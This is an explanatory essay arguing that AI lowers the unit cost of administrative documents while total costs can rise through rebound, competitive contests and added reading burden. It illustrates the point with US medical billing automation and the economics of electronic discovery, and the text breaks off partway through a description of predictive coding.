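# Why AI efficiency gains in administrative work may not reduce total costs

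## How a task can get cheaper while the total bill does not fall

Administrative work is the preparing, sending, checking and answering of documents used to decide who gets paid, admitted, hired or heard. Examples include insurance claims, lawsuits, grant applications and tax returns. Most of this work is reading and writing, and generative AI (software that produces text on request) now does much of both at very low cost. This lowers the unit cost, meaning the cost of producing one document. The total cost, which is what senders and readers together spend on all the documents, also depends on how many documents people send, how long they make them, and how much work each one creates for the recipient.

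Suppose 1,000 people a year file a claim with an office. Each claim costs the sender $100 in time and fees, and the office spends $50 checking and answering it, so the total cost is $150,000 a year. Then an AI tool cuts the sender's cost to $40 but leaves the office's cost at $50. If the same 1,000 people file, the total falls to $90,000, a saving of $60,000.

But some people who would not spend $100 on a claim will spend $40.

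| | Filings | Senders spend | Office spends | Total | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | |
| With AI | 1,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | 0% |
| With AI | 1,500 | $60,000 | $75,000 | $135,000 | 75% |
| With AI | 2,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 | 150% |

Rebound is the share of an expected saving that is lost because volume or effort rises when the unit cost falls. At 1,500 filings, $45,000 of the expected $60,000 saving is lost, a rebound of 75 percent. At 2,000 filings, the total cost is $30,000 higher than before the tool was introduced. Economists call a rebound above 100 percent backfire, and in this example it begins at about 1,667 filings.

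The senders in the bottom row file twice as much as before and spend $20,000 less doing it. In a survey, they would correctly report that AI had saved them money, but the office's bill has doubled.

### How strongly volume responds to price

Price elasticity is the percentage by which quantity rises for each 1 percent fall in price. Here the price is what a filing costs its sender, and senders' total spending is that price times the number of filings. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the increase in filings offsets the lower price, so total spending stays the same. In that case, a cut from $100 to $40 would raise the number of filings from 1,000 to 2,500, and senders would still spend $100,000. After a price cut, senders spend more in total if elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

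An elasticity of only about 0.76 is enough for a price cut of this size to raise filings from 1,000 to 2,000. Total cost rises even though the elasticity is below 1, because each filing still costs the reader $50. For a small price cut, total cost rises when the elasticity exceeds the sender's share of the combined cost of a filing. That share falls from two thirds ($100 of $150) to four ninths ($40 of $90), and the break-even elasticity over the whole cut is about 0.56. As the sender's cost approaches zero, so does the break-even elasticity, because almost all of the remaining cost falls on the reader and every additional filing adds to it.

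In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons called the belief that more economical engines would spare Britain's coal "wholly a confusion of ideas". As Chang (2026) retells the argument in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, James Watt's steam engine did the same work with much less coal, so industries that could not afford steam power before began to buy it, and coal consumption rose. Keynes found Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). People now use "Jevons paradox" for any case of backfire, but full backfire seems to be unusual. In the energy research that Chang cites, rebounds typically run from 20 to 40 percent before any economy-wide effects.

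Those energy figures are a poor guide to paperwork and could understate or overstate the rebound. In the filing example, someone has to read each document, and that added cost, which has no counterpart in coal use, means a smaller increase in volume is enough to cause backfire. On the other hand, the volume of much paperwork is naturally limited. A household files one tax return a year, however cheap filing gets.

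Filings that people make only because filing became cheaper are induced demand, a term also used in research on roads. Chang cites a study of American cities in which traffic on urban interstates grew about one for one with new road capacity. Bank tellers are a closer parallel to office work. Chang, drawing on the economist James Bessen, reports that cash machines cut the tellers needed in a branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, and that cheaper branches led banks to open 43 percent more of them in cities. Together, these figures imply that the new branches offset roughly 80 percent of the labour saving. That is a large rebound but short of backfire, though Chang adds that total teller employment grew.

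### When documents compete with each other

The work put into each document can also rise, because many documents compete with others. A plaintiff's brief has to beat the defendant's, and a grant proposal has to beat other proposals. This can produce an arms race, in which rivals each raise their effort because the result depends on who does more or better. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that if both parties in a court case become more productive, "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward", and the same result takes more legal work than before.

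Economists have a standard way to model this, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on the effort people spend competing for favours and rents. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the resulting literature and lists elections, lobbying, lawsuits and prize competitions among its applications. In the simplest version, two sides dispute a prize worth *V*. One side writes *x* pages of argument and the other writes *y*, every page costs its writer *c*, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages. The first side therefore expects to come away with

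V · x/(x + y) − c · x.

An additional page raises that side's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so the page is worth V · y/(x + y)² to it. The side keeps writing until the next page is worth exactly what it costs. The other side reasons the same way, and since the two are identical they end up writing equally much. Setting *y* equal to *x* turns the condition into V/(4x) = c, which gives

x = V/(4c) pages, and spending of c · x = V/4.

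Each side spends a quarter of the prize whatever a page costs, so cheaper pages do not reduce total spending.

In a hypothetical lawsuit over $10,000, each side writes 25 pages at $100 a page, spending $2,500. AI then halves the cost of a page for both. If they stuck to 25 pages, each would save $1,250, but at that length another page is still worth $100 to either side and costs only $50. So each side writes 50 pages and again spends $2,500, with the same even chance of winning as before. The judge, whose reading costs $20 a page, now has to read 100 pages instead of 50, which raises the reading cost from $1,000 to $2,000. The dispute as a whole now costs $7,000, up from $6,000.

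Conversely, making arguments more expensive can lower the total bill. *Choosing ADR or Litigation* (Deffains, Demougin and Desrieux, 2016) compares courts with private dispute resolution in a contest of this type. It assumes that effective arguments cost more to make in court, and finds that court can still be the more efficient forum.

*Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, by Katz, uses a model closer to a real courtroom. The judge's decision depends on each side's arguments, the underlying merits and chance, and additional research yields fewer and fewer new arguments. With even merits and particular choices for the research and chance terms, the probability of winning reduces to the same share-of-effort rule. Katz also finds, under more general conditions, that both sides put in more effort when their costs fall. However, the result that total spending stays exactly the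 same does depend on the simple rule.

If only one side gets the tool, the two sides have unequal costs, c₁ and c₂. In Corchón's solution, both still spend the same amount, V · c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)², where V is the value of the prize. If one side's cost is half the other's, each spends two ninths of the prize, slightly less than the quarter each would spend if their costs were equal.

| $10,000 lawsuit | Neither has AI | Only side A has AI | Both have AI |
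|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from A | 25 | 44 | 50 |
| Pages from B | 25 | 22 | 50 |
| A's chance of winning | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Each side spends | $2,500 | $2,222 | $2,500 |
| Judge's reading | $1,000 | $1,333 | $2,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $5,778 | $7,000 |

Total spending falls in the middle column because only A has the tool, which gives it an advantage over B. B's pages now make less difference, so B writes fewer of them and A has less to counter, but the saving lasts only until B buys the tool too.

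Buying the tool raises what B can expect after legal costs from $1,111 (middle column) to $2,500 (right-hand column), a gain of $1,389. A gained $1,944 by buying first. If the tool costs less than $1,389 per case, each side does better to buy it whatever the other does, but once both have bought it, each is worse off than at the start by the price of the tool. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the same structure in the market for junior research jobs, where a supervisor who uses AI to improve an assistant's record lowers the chances of other supervisors' assistants.

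When only one side gets a new tool, total spending does not always fall, even temporarily. Katz finds that a change in one party's cost can raise or lower total spending, because parties spend the most on close cases. If the stronger side gets the tool, the case becomes less close and the weaker side cuts back. If the weaker side gets it, the case becomes closer and the stronger side spends more in response. AI that makes a tenant more evenly matched with a landlord's law firm may be good for other reasons, but by this reasoning it could well raise the combined legal bill.

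### Where the contest model breaks down

The result that total spending stays the same depends on three assumptions: a fixed prize, no cap on effort and a constant cost per page. Real administrative work often violates at least one of them, and the violations do not all change spending in the same direction.

Corchón also covers contests in which effort adds to the prize, as it would if a more thorough claim supported a larger award. Suppose every page in the lawsuit adds $20 to the $10,000 prize. Halving the cost of a page from $100 to $50 then raises each side's spending by a third, from $3,125 to $4,167. If a page costs less to write than it adds to the prize, the model sets no limit on how many pages each side writes, so Corchón rules that case out by assumption.

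A cap on effort, by contrast, preserves the entire saving. If the court limits each side to 25 pages, both sides write 25 pages at $50, spend $1,250 each, and the judge still reads 50 pages. The total falls from $6,000 to $3,500. A weaker remedy is for readers to be less swayed by volume. In Corchón's formulas, spending is proportional to an exponent that measures how strongly effort sways the decision, so halving the exponent halves the spending.

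The assumption of a constant cost per page is less secure, because for a human writer the fiftieth page is usually harder than the fifth. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the formula for costs that rise with effort. If cost grows with the square of the page count, two rivals together spend a quarter of the prize, instead of the half they would spend at a constant cost per page. Halving the whole cost schedule still leaves their spending unchanged, though the page count rises by about 41 percent instead of doubling, which leaves less to read. A tool that makes the fiftieth page cost no more than the fifth is more worrying, because by the same formula it would raise spending from a quarter of the prize to half. Evening out the cost of pages in this way seems to be at least part of what text generators do.

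The number of rivals can also change. When *n* equal contenders compete for a prize worth V, together they spend V · (n − 1)/n, which is half the prize for two contenders and 90 percent of it for ten. Cheaper pages do not attract newcomers in this model, because each contender's expected gain is V/n², which does not depend on the cost of a page. Newcomers are attracted by a lower fixed cost of taking part, such as the trouble of finding the right form, learning the rules or hiring a lawyer. Economists call this trouble friction, and it keeps many people out of many procedures. *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) treats a plaintiff's decision to sue as this kind of choice about whether to take part.

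Suppose entering a competition for a $10,000 grant costs each applicant $2,500 in time and trouble, on top of what they spend on the proposal itself. Two people will find it worthwhile to enter. If AI cuts the entry cost to $400, five people will. Combined entry costs fall from $5,000 to $2,000, but combined spending on proposals rises from $5,000 to $8,000. The total is $10,000 in both cases, which is the full value of the grant.

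Applications for jobs and university places also differ from lawsuits because the effort is partly meant to reveal how good the applicant is. Economists call this signalling, and Frankel and Kartik find a result for it much like the one for contests. They measure waste as the share of the applicant's potential gain that goes into proving quality. In their central case this share is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how quickly the effort gets easier as applicants' true quality rises. In the textbook example both are 1, so half the gain is wasted. The formula does not include the difficulty of the task, so making a test uniformly easier or harder does not change the share wasted. But AI may help weak applicants more than strong ones, which would lower σ. If σ fell from 1 to one half with β still at 1, waste would rise from one half to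 two thirds. The formula applies only while effort still reveals how good applicants are, so it would not apply if AI let everyone send in the same polished application.

As the cost of producing a page approaches zero, the simple contest model implausibly predicts that the number of pages will grow without limit, beyond what any judge or grant panel could read. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could bring the cost of effort in research funding close to zero, but leaves that case to future work with a different model. Curl and colleagues expect human decision-makers' time to become the limit in law, with judges taking longer over cases or delegating more of them.

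### Whose cost, and for what

In the lawsuit, the defendant may pay the plaintiff $10,000. This is a transfer, which makes one side poorer and the other richer by the same amount without using anyone's working time. The time the lawyers and judge spend on the case is a resource cost, because they could have spent it on something else. Adding the transfer to the resource cost overstates the harm. If an AI tool helps a hospital collect $1 million more from insurers for treatment it would have given anyway, the insurers' customers have a real grievance, but the cost to society as a whole is the effort spent pursuing and resisting the claim. Transfers still matter because both sides will put more effort into a document when more money depends on it.

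Savings also depend on whose costs are counted. In the filing example, each sender can accurately report a 60 percent cost reduction, even in the row where the total rises by a fifth. In the lawsuit, the first side to adopt AI gains $1,944, most of it at the other side's expense, and loses that gain when the other side catches up. A case study of an early adopter would show the gain but miss the opponent's loss and the judge's extra reading. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) suggests something similar about computer security, where part of the benefit of a firm's defences is that attackers target somebody else. This problem will come up repeatedly because evidence from single organisations is by far the easiest kind to collect.

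A rebound percentage does not measure what the additional documents are worth. Chang sees the growth in legal work as mostly good, citing a finding that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. If the 500 new filings in the 1,500-filing row come from people with sound claims who used to give up, the system hears 50 percent more people and still costs $15,000 less than before, so it would be perverse to call the result a 75 percent loss. Curl and colleagues are more doubtful, at least about additional work inside a dispute. Parties sometimes create extra work to drive up the other side's costs, and even when the arguments improve, they see no guarantee that the benefit covers the cost.

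The filing example gives a rough way to sort good additional volume from bad. The new filers stayed away at $100 and came in at $40, so their claims are worth between $40 and $100 to them. Each filing costs $90 once the office's time is included. A claim worth $95 to its sender is therefore worth having and one worth $50 is not, but both senders will file because neither pays for the office's time. The method is only approximate because a claim's value to its sender can overstate its value to everyone, as when it merely shifts money from one party to another, or understate it, as when a complaint exposes a practice that harms thousands of other people. Corchón draws a similar distinction between contests over monopoly rights, which a planner concerned with social welfare would stop, and contests in research and development, which the same planner might subsidise.

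## Electronic medical billing in the United States before generative AI

American hospitals, clinics and insurers began moving their paperwork onto computers decades before generative AI, and the federal government spent tens of billions of dollars to speed up the change. Medical billing therefore provides one of the longest records of how total administrative costs change when each document becomes cheaper to process.

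### How a medical bill travels

Suppose a patient with a persistent cough visits a clinic. Before the visit, the staff check that the patient's insurance is valid. For some treatments, the doctor must also get the insurer's approval in advance (prior authorization). The doctor examines the patient and writes notes. Then the doctor, or a specialist called a coder, translates the notes into diagnosis codes for what the patient had and procedure codes for what the clinic did. The clinic sends the codes to the insurer as a claim. The insurer checks the claim against its rules and then pays it, asks for supporting documents, or refuses to pay (a denial). After a denial, the clinic can correct the claim and resubmit it, or appeal by asking the insurer to reconsider.

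Insurers deny many claims for reasons that have little to do with medicine. *AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (Berenji et al., 2026) cites a survey in which the causes of denials included missing or inaccurate data (50 percent), authorization problems (35 percent) and incomplete patient registration (32 percent).

The codes also determine how much the insurer pays. Office visits are coded by complexity, and higher levels pay more. For most hospital stays, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays a fixed sum based on the patient's diagnostic category, and recording an additional illness can move the patient into a better-paid category. A fuller note can therefore increase the payment, which Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes as an incentive to document as completely as possible. In the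 contest model, this means that effort adds to the prize. Coding intensity is how severe or complex patients' conditions appear in the codes, and upcoding means choosing codes that overstate that severity or complexity.

### Electronic claims, electronic records and the savings forecast

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to standard formats for the electronic messages that providers and insurers exchange. ADA News' *Benefit verification drives increased administrative spending in dental offices* explains that a dental office can check a patient's coverage by sending an automated message in the HIPAA format instead of telephoning the insurer. The standards govern the form of the message but leave each insurer largely free to decide what evidence it wants before it pays.

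The second push was the HITECH Act of 2009, which offered hospitals and doctors federal payments for adopting electronic health records and using them in specified ways. Berenji and colleagues put the federal cost at $38 billion. HealthLeaders (2015) reports that the share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 59 percent in 2013 to 75 percent in 2014. More than 95 percent of eligible hospitals met the programme's criteria by 2016, according to *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*.

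The best-known forecast of the savings came from RAND, an American research institute. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) estimated that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion of this would come from greater efficiency and the rest from avoiding harmful drug errors.

Savings on paperwork (typing up dictated notes, fetching paper charts and keeping hospital medical records) made up only about $5.6 billion, or 7 percent, of the $77 billion. Shorter hospital stays accounted for $34.7 billion, nurses' time for $13.7 billion and lower drug use outside hospitals for $11 billion. The estimate left out savings on billing transactions. The $81 billion is therefore a poor example of a failed forecast about billing, although people often remember it as one.

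The estimate was also conditional on hospitals adopting connected systems widely and using them well. Hillestad and colleagues wrote that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen." They left out several possible benefits, which would make the estimate too low. But when earlier research had found that a system saved nothing or did harm, they generally attributed this to poor implementation, which pushes the estimate up. The sponsors included Cerner and General Electric, which both sold such systems.

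Two RAND colleagues, Kellermann and Jones (2013), revisited the forecast eight years later in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*. They noted that annual health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion while care was at best marginally better. In their view, the forecast's preconditions had not been met. Only about 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals had even a basic system, and most systems could not exchange records with each other. Insurers still mostly paid a fee for each service, and many vendors designed their products mainly to support documentation and billing. In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), Kellermann blamed the design of the systems rather than any "lack of potential".

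The growth in spending is weak evidence for or against the forecast savings. A saving of $81 billion is about 4 percent of $2 trillion, and eight years of rising prices and population growth could easily hide it. A bigger problem is that Kellermann and Jones still expected the savings to arrive once the preconditions were met, and a forecast is very hard to test if every failure is attributed to bad implementation.

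By about 2016, slow adoption was no longer a good explanation for the missing savings. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* found many detailed studies in which health computing added value, but none that showed a favourable effect across the industry. *Financial Effects of Health Information Technology*, a literature review, associates such systems with cost savings and revenue gains. The revenue gains are probably mostly transfers from insurers. The RAND team expected savings from fewer laboratory tests and scans, but in one study of doctors' practices, electronic access to results may have raised the number of tests by 40 to 70 percent. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* cites that study, but itself links electronic records to savings.

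### What a transaction costs

The main evidence is the CAQH Index, an annual survey of routine exchanges such as coverage checks, claims, claim status enquiries and payments. It is produced by the Council for Affordable Quality Healthcare, an industry alliance that promotes automation and sells advice on it. In the latest edition, CAQH (2025) puts a medical provider's average cost at $2.65 for an electronic transaction and about $8 for a manual one. The exchanges that remain manual tend to be those in which someone has to justify a treatment or a charge. Medical insurers now receive 98 percent of claims fully electronically, but only 40 percent of prior authorization requests and 24 percent of the supporting documents that accompany claims.

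| CAQH edition | Medical transactions | Total spending | Spending per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55.1 billion | $82.7 billion | $1.50 |
| 2024 | 62.3 billion | $83.0 billion | $1.33 |
| 2025 | 68.8 billion | $75.3 billion | $1.09 |

The last column is spending divided by volume. It is lower than $2.65, presumably because most messages are of the cheapest kinds.

Between the first and last rows, spending per transaction fell by 27 percent, but total spending fell by only 9 percent because volume rose by 25 percent. If volume had stayed at 55.1 billion transactions, the industry would have spent about $60 billion, a saving of $22.4 billion. It actually saved $7.4 billion. If the lower cost caused all the growth in volume, the rebound was 67 percent.

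That estimate is too high, because some of the growth would have happened anyway. The number of Americans over 65 rises by roughly 3 percent a year. If the underlying need for transactions grew at that pace, the rebound would be 48 percent. This figure could still be too high or too low. Many additional coverage checks at a few cents each would lower the average cost without making any particular transaction cheaper. The last row also covers an unusual year. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that relays claims and payments, temporarily forced many providers back to manual work.

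The longer record is less consistent. The American Hospital Association's *Health care administrative transactions cost $18B more last year* reports that spending on the transactions in the index reached $60 billion in 2022, up more than 40 percent in a year, and attributes the increase to staffing costs and greater use of health care. In BenefitsPRO's *Health plans, providers can save nearly $25B annually by automating transactions* (2023), CAQH's chief policy officer says that the trend towards greater efficiency continued through that year. Both could be true, since higher wages and more patients can outweigh a gain in efficiency. But such a large increase is also a reason to be cautious about comparing editions of the index published many years apart.

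With that caution, CAQH's estimate of how much the industry could save by automating its remaining manual transactions has about doubled over a decade of automation. The estimate was $9.4 billion in the 2016 edition, as reported in *Reducing Manual Business Transactions Could Save Healthcare $9.4B* (Pennic, 2017). It was $16.3 billion on 2019 data, nearly $25 billion in the 2022 edition and about $21 billion in the latest. Changes in the survey may explain part of the increase, as may growth in transaction volume and in the cost of the remaining manual work.

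### What a whole bill costs

Transactions are a small part of what providers and insurers spend on billing and insurance. CAQH puts medical and dental transactions together at about $82 billion a year, while the Center for American Progress' *Excess Administrative Costs Burden U.S. Health Care System* put the total at about $496 billion a year in 2019. Most of the money goes to work surrounding the transactions, such as writing notes, choosing codes and disputing denials.

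In *Administrative Costs Associated With Physician Billing and Insurance-Related Activities*, Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) measured the cost of billing at a large academic health system in North Carolina that had adopted a modern electronic health record in 2014. They interviewed 27 administrators and 34 doctors, mapped every step from scheduling a visit to receiving payment, and multiplied the minutes each step took by the pay rate of the person who did it.

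| Type of visit | Minutes of billing work | Cost | Share of doctors' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 13 | $20.49 | 14.5% |
| Emergency, patient sent home | 32 | $61.54 | 25.2% |
| Hospital stay without surgery | 73 | $124.26 | 8.0% |
| Day surgery | 75 | $170.40 | 13.4% |
| Surgery with a hospital stay | 100 | $215.10 | 3.1% |

(The last column leaves out the hospital's own billing costs, which the cost column includes.)

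This amounts to nearly $100,000 a year for a primary care doctor. The health system had just over 1,600 doctors, and its billing organisation employed more than 1,500 people.

Studies from before modern electronic records put doctors' billing costs at 10 to 14 percent of revenue. In North Carolina, primary care billing cost 14.5 percent. The comparison is limited because the earlier researchers used other methods at other places, and a share of revenue also changes when fees change. It still makes a large fall in cost unlikely, particularly because the North Carolina site was a favourable one, where billing was already centralised and Tseng and colleagues found no obvious duplication or waste. Their figures include only the part of the record system's cost that the health system charged to the billing office. Counting the full price of the system raises the cost of a primary care bill to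 $32.52, though that assumes the hospital bought the system entirely for billing.

The breakdown of the $20.49 helps explain why automation achieved so little. The billing office's work after the visit costs $4.22, the doctor's own time on billing tasks $6.36, registration $3.82 and overhead $6.10. If software made all of the billing office's work after the visit free, the clinic would save about a fifth of the cost, plus some overhead. An electronic record can generate a bill automatically, but only after a highly paid doctor has entered the information it needs. Tseng and colleagues blame the many insurers' differing requirements, contracts and prices. Their total excludes insurers' own costs, which they think could more than double it.

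Several members of the team later applied the same method in other countries. *Billing And Insurance–Related Administrative Costs* (Richman, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) compared the North Carolina results with those from six sites in five other countries. The cost of billing for a hospital stay ranged from $6 in Canada to $215 in the United States, but only the American figure is for a stay with surgery. Using the American figure for a stay without surgery reduces the ratio from 36 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The Canadian figure also covers only a doctor's bill, since Ontario pays its hospitals largely through fixed budgets.

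The foreign sites' low costs came from how billing was organized rather than from better computers. In the Netherlands, doctors document care with the same codes used for billing, so nobody has to translate clinical codes into billing codes. In Ontario, doctors enter the codes themselves from a single schedule and use only a few for most of their work. Germany and the Netherlands have many private insurers, but most codes have the same contract terms across insurers. The German and Singaporean sites took about half an hour to explain the expected charges to each patient before treatment, and spent far less than the American site on correcting bills and settling disputes afterwards.

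Richman and colleagues conclude that extensive coding, rather than higher wages, is the main reason for high American costs. Their figures for Singapore fit this less well, since lower pay accounts for nearly half of its cost advantage. Australia also fits less well, with costs at 80 percent of the American level despite a mixed public and private system. The study used volunteer sites, typically one per country, and the team was hesitant to generalise.

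Canada's $6 may also be too low. Ontario's doctors bill the province on something close to an honour system, and in 2018 the province's auditor general warned that the government was doing too little to police fraud. Some of what American insurers spend on checking claims presumably prevents improper payments, so a cheaper system could lose part of its paperwork savings to payments it should not have made.

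### Whether electronic records raised the amounts billed

Electronic records could also raise spending by making patients look sicker on paper. Templates can fill in a complete examination with one click, and doctors can copy last week's findings into today's note. The *New York Times* reported in 2012, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective* (2013), that hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they changed the codes for emergency patients. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* cites a 47 percent rise in Medicare payments at hospitals that received subsidies for electronic records, compared with 32 percent at hospitals without such records. But the hospitals that adopted early may have been growing faster anyway.

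Researchers who tried to address this problem found small effects or none. *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality* (Agha, 2014) followed 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005 and compared each hospital's Medicare admissions before and after it adopted the technology. Billed charges rose by 1.3 percent, though the increase was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the study found no sign of savings even five years after adoption. Charges are list prices, however, and usually differ from what Medicare pays.

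Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, studied order-entry systems, the part of the electronic record that supplies default templates and allows copying between charts. They found that hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting these systems, which they estimate cost Medicare about $1 billion a year. To study whether audits reduced this effect, they chose four states that Medicare's Recovery Audit Program, which looks for improper payments, had reached at different times (Bauer College of Business, *Reducing Healthcare Costs*, 2021). The effect was weaker where auditors were at work, and weakest where they had learned to recognise templates and copied text.

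Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found no effect of electronic records on hospitals' Medicare billing. They compared 393 hospitals that adopted new electronic records between 2008 and 2012 with 782 that did not, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: 'No evidence' that EHR adoption leads to upcoding*. Billing rose at essentially identical rates in both groups, even among for-profit hospitals and others with the most reason to upcode, according to University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds* (2014). Adler-Milstein had expected this because she thought hospitals were already billing for as much as they could. *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology* even links health information technology to slightly lower recorded severity.

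These results conflict less than they appear to. Medicare pays well over $100 billion a year for hospital stays, so the $1 billion in Ganju and colleagues' estimate is less than 1 percent of that spending, and a comparison of about 1,200 hospitals could miss a difference that small. The studies also cover different years and different parts of the record system. Most of them are consistent with an effect between zero and about 1 percent.

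Coding intensity can rise because hospitals inflate their bills or because they record real illnesses that they used to leave out, and the two look the same in claims data. Jianjing Lin and Keith Joiner separated them in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (2025) by using the findings of Medicare's auditors, who compare bills with medical records. UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines* reports that, across 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015, hospitals with advanced records had no more overpayments than others, but underpayments were 11.7 percent lower, and 49.6 percent lower at for-profit hospitals. This is good evidence for more complete coding, but weaker evidence that hospitals would avoid inflating bills without audits, since the audits may have deterred them.

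Either way, Medicare pays more for the same treatment. Most of the increase is a transfer from Medicare to hospitals, but it can still lead to an arms race in coding. Bauer College of Business reports that the researchers worry Medicare may respond to higher codes by cutting its rates. A hospital that codes thoroughly would then earn roughly what it did before, while one that doesn't would lose money, so all hospitals would be under pressure to code thoroughly.

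### What absorbed the saving

Both Tseng and Richman and their colleagues point to the variety of insurers' rules. This variety convincingly explains why American billing is expensive. It explains less convincingly why billing hasn't become cheaper, because American providers dealt with many insurers long before they had computers. Rules could have absorbed the savings only if they multiplied as complying with them became easier. This clearly happened at least once, in 2011, when Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses it records for a hospital stay from 9 to 24. Software can handle the additional codes easily, but a clerk would find them tedious. The codes may well have improved the data, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth in rules is due to easier compliance.

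Berenji and colleagues suspect that insurers deliberately change their procedures when providers get too good at meeting them, because insurers gain by delaying payment. They propose that record vendors charge insurers for each rule change, so that insurers bear some of the cost of supplying the information they request. They do not measure how often insurers behave this way.

The main rival explanation is that the population has become older and sicker. This must account for some of the growth in transactions, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute accepts it as part of the reason that complex office visits have become more common. But Tseng and colleagues measured the cost of a single bill, and population growth cannot explain why that cost has not visibly fallen as a share of the fee. Sicker patients could explain some of it, since they need more codes, but a routine primary care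 visit still took 13 minutes of billing work. Rising wages also matter, because most of the cost is labour. The simplest explanation is that automation made it cheaper to send a claim, while most of the cost lay in preparing and disputing it.

The cost of billing without automation is harder to estimate. CAQH estimates that automation saves the industry $258 billion a year. Adding the $82 billion the industry actually spends gives $340 billion for 74 billion medical and dental transactions, or about $4.60 each. CAQH thus seems to assume that without computers the industry would have made all 74 billion transactions in more expensive ways. That would be more than 200 telephone calls, letters and faxes a year for every American, and the industry would not have attempted so many on paper.

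At $4.60 each, $82 billion would pay for about 18 billion transactions. So automation has lowered total spending on transactions only if a paper system serving today's patients would have handled at least a quarter as many transactions as the electronic one does. It might have, since every bill needs at least a claim and a payment. But 18 billion transactions is about 50 for every American, and clerks who had to telephone for each coverage check would surely have made fewer checks. The additional checks have some value, since some of them prevent denials or spare a patient an unexpected bill, but they can't all be counted as savings. A clinic that tried to meet today's requirements on paper would certainly spend more than $20.49 on a primary care bill, but without computers, insurers might never have imposed so many requirements.

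## Electronic discovery: cheaper document review and rising legal spending

Unlike providers and insurers, who have to keep doing business with each other, the two sides in a lawsuit are open opponents. American law lets each side make the other search its files during discovery, the stage of a civil case before any trial. Like medical billing, discovery moved from paper to computers well before generative AI. Software then began to take over reading the documents, which was the most expensive part.

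### Who pays for the search

Suppose a former employee sues a manufacturer for unfair dismissal and asks for every email from the past five years that mentions her. The company's lawyers have to find the emails and pick out the responsive ones, meaning those that fall within the request. They then hold back privileged emails, such as the company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers. The company normally pays for this work, because otherwise a plaintiff with little money could never prove a case when the evidence is in the defendant's files.

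But it also means that a request costs very little to write and can be very expensive to answer. If answering will cost the manufacturer $500,000, it saves money by settling for $300,000, even if the claim is worthless and the manufacturer would win. Curl and colleagues cite a standard premise of litigation economics that the side facing higher costs settles on worse terms. A lawyer can therefore gain by requesting more than the case needs.

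The answering side can retaliate by burying the few damaging documents among thousands of useless ones. Curl and colleagues retell the story of lawyers who printed their documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to sicken whoever had to read them. Electronic files ended that trick but made burying documents easier, because copying a million irrelevant emails costs almost nothing. The underlying problem is that the side doing the search works on its opponent's behalf and would prefer that the opponent find nothing.

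Judge Frank Easterbrook compared discovery to nuclear war. The comparison suggests that two companies with huge archives both have a reason to hold back, because each can do the other great damage by demanding a search. The dismissed employee has few files to search, so the manufacturer cannot threaten her in the same way.

### What RAND found in 2012

In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND examined what companies spend to answer these requests. They recruited eight very large companies, asked each to choose at least five cases, and obtained usable cost data on 57 cases. Pace and Zakaras acknowledge that the sample does not represent corporate litigation in general, because the companies volunteered and chose their own cases.

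Typically, collection (finding and copying the files) took 8 percent of the spending. Processing, which includes removing duplicates and converting files into a form people can read, took 19 percent. The other 73 percent went to review, in which lawyers decide what to hand over and what to withhold. These figures cover only the side that produces the documents, not the side that requested them, which also has to read them.

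Pace and Zakaras wanted to cut review costs by three quarters, to about the level of processing costs. They doubted that cheaper labour could achieve this, because the pay of temporary lawyers had probably fallen as far as it would go. Faster reading had limits too. The highest claimed speed was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words and take in half of them.

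Human review was also less reliable than its cost might suggest. In one study that Pace and Zakaras describe, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team found 23 percent of the families responsive and another found 54 percent.

### How predictive coding works

Their preferred solution was predictive coding, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions about some of the documents and applies what it learned to the rest. It works much like a spam filter.

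1. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark each one as responsive or not.
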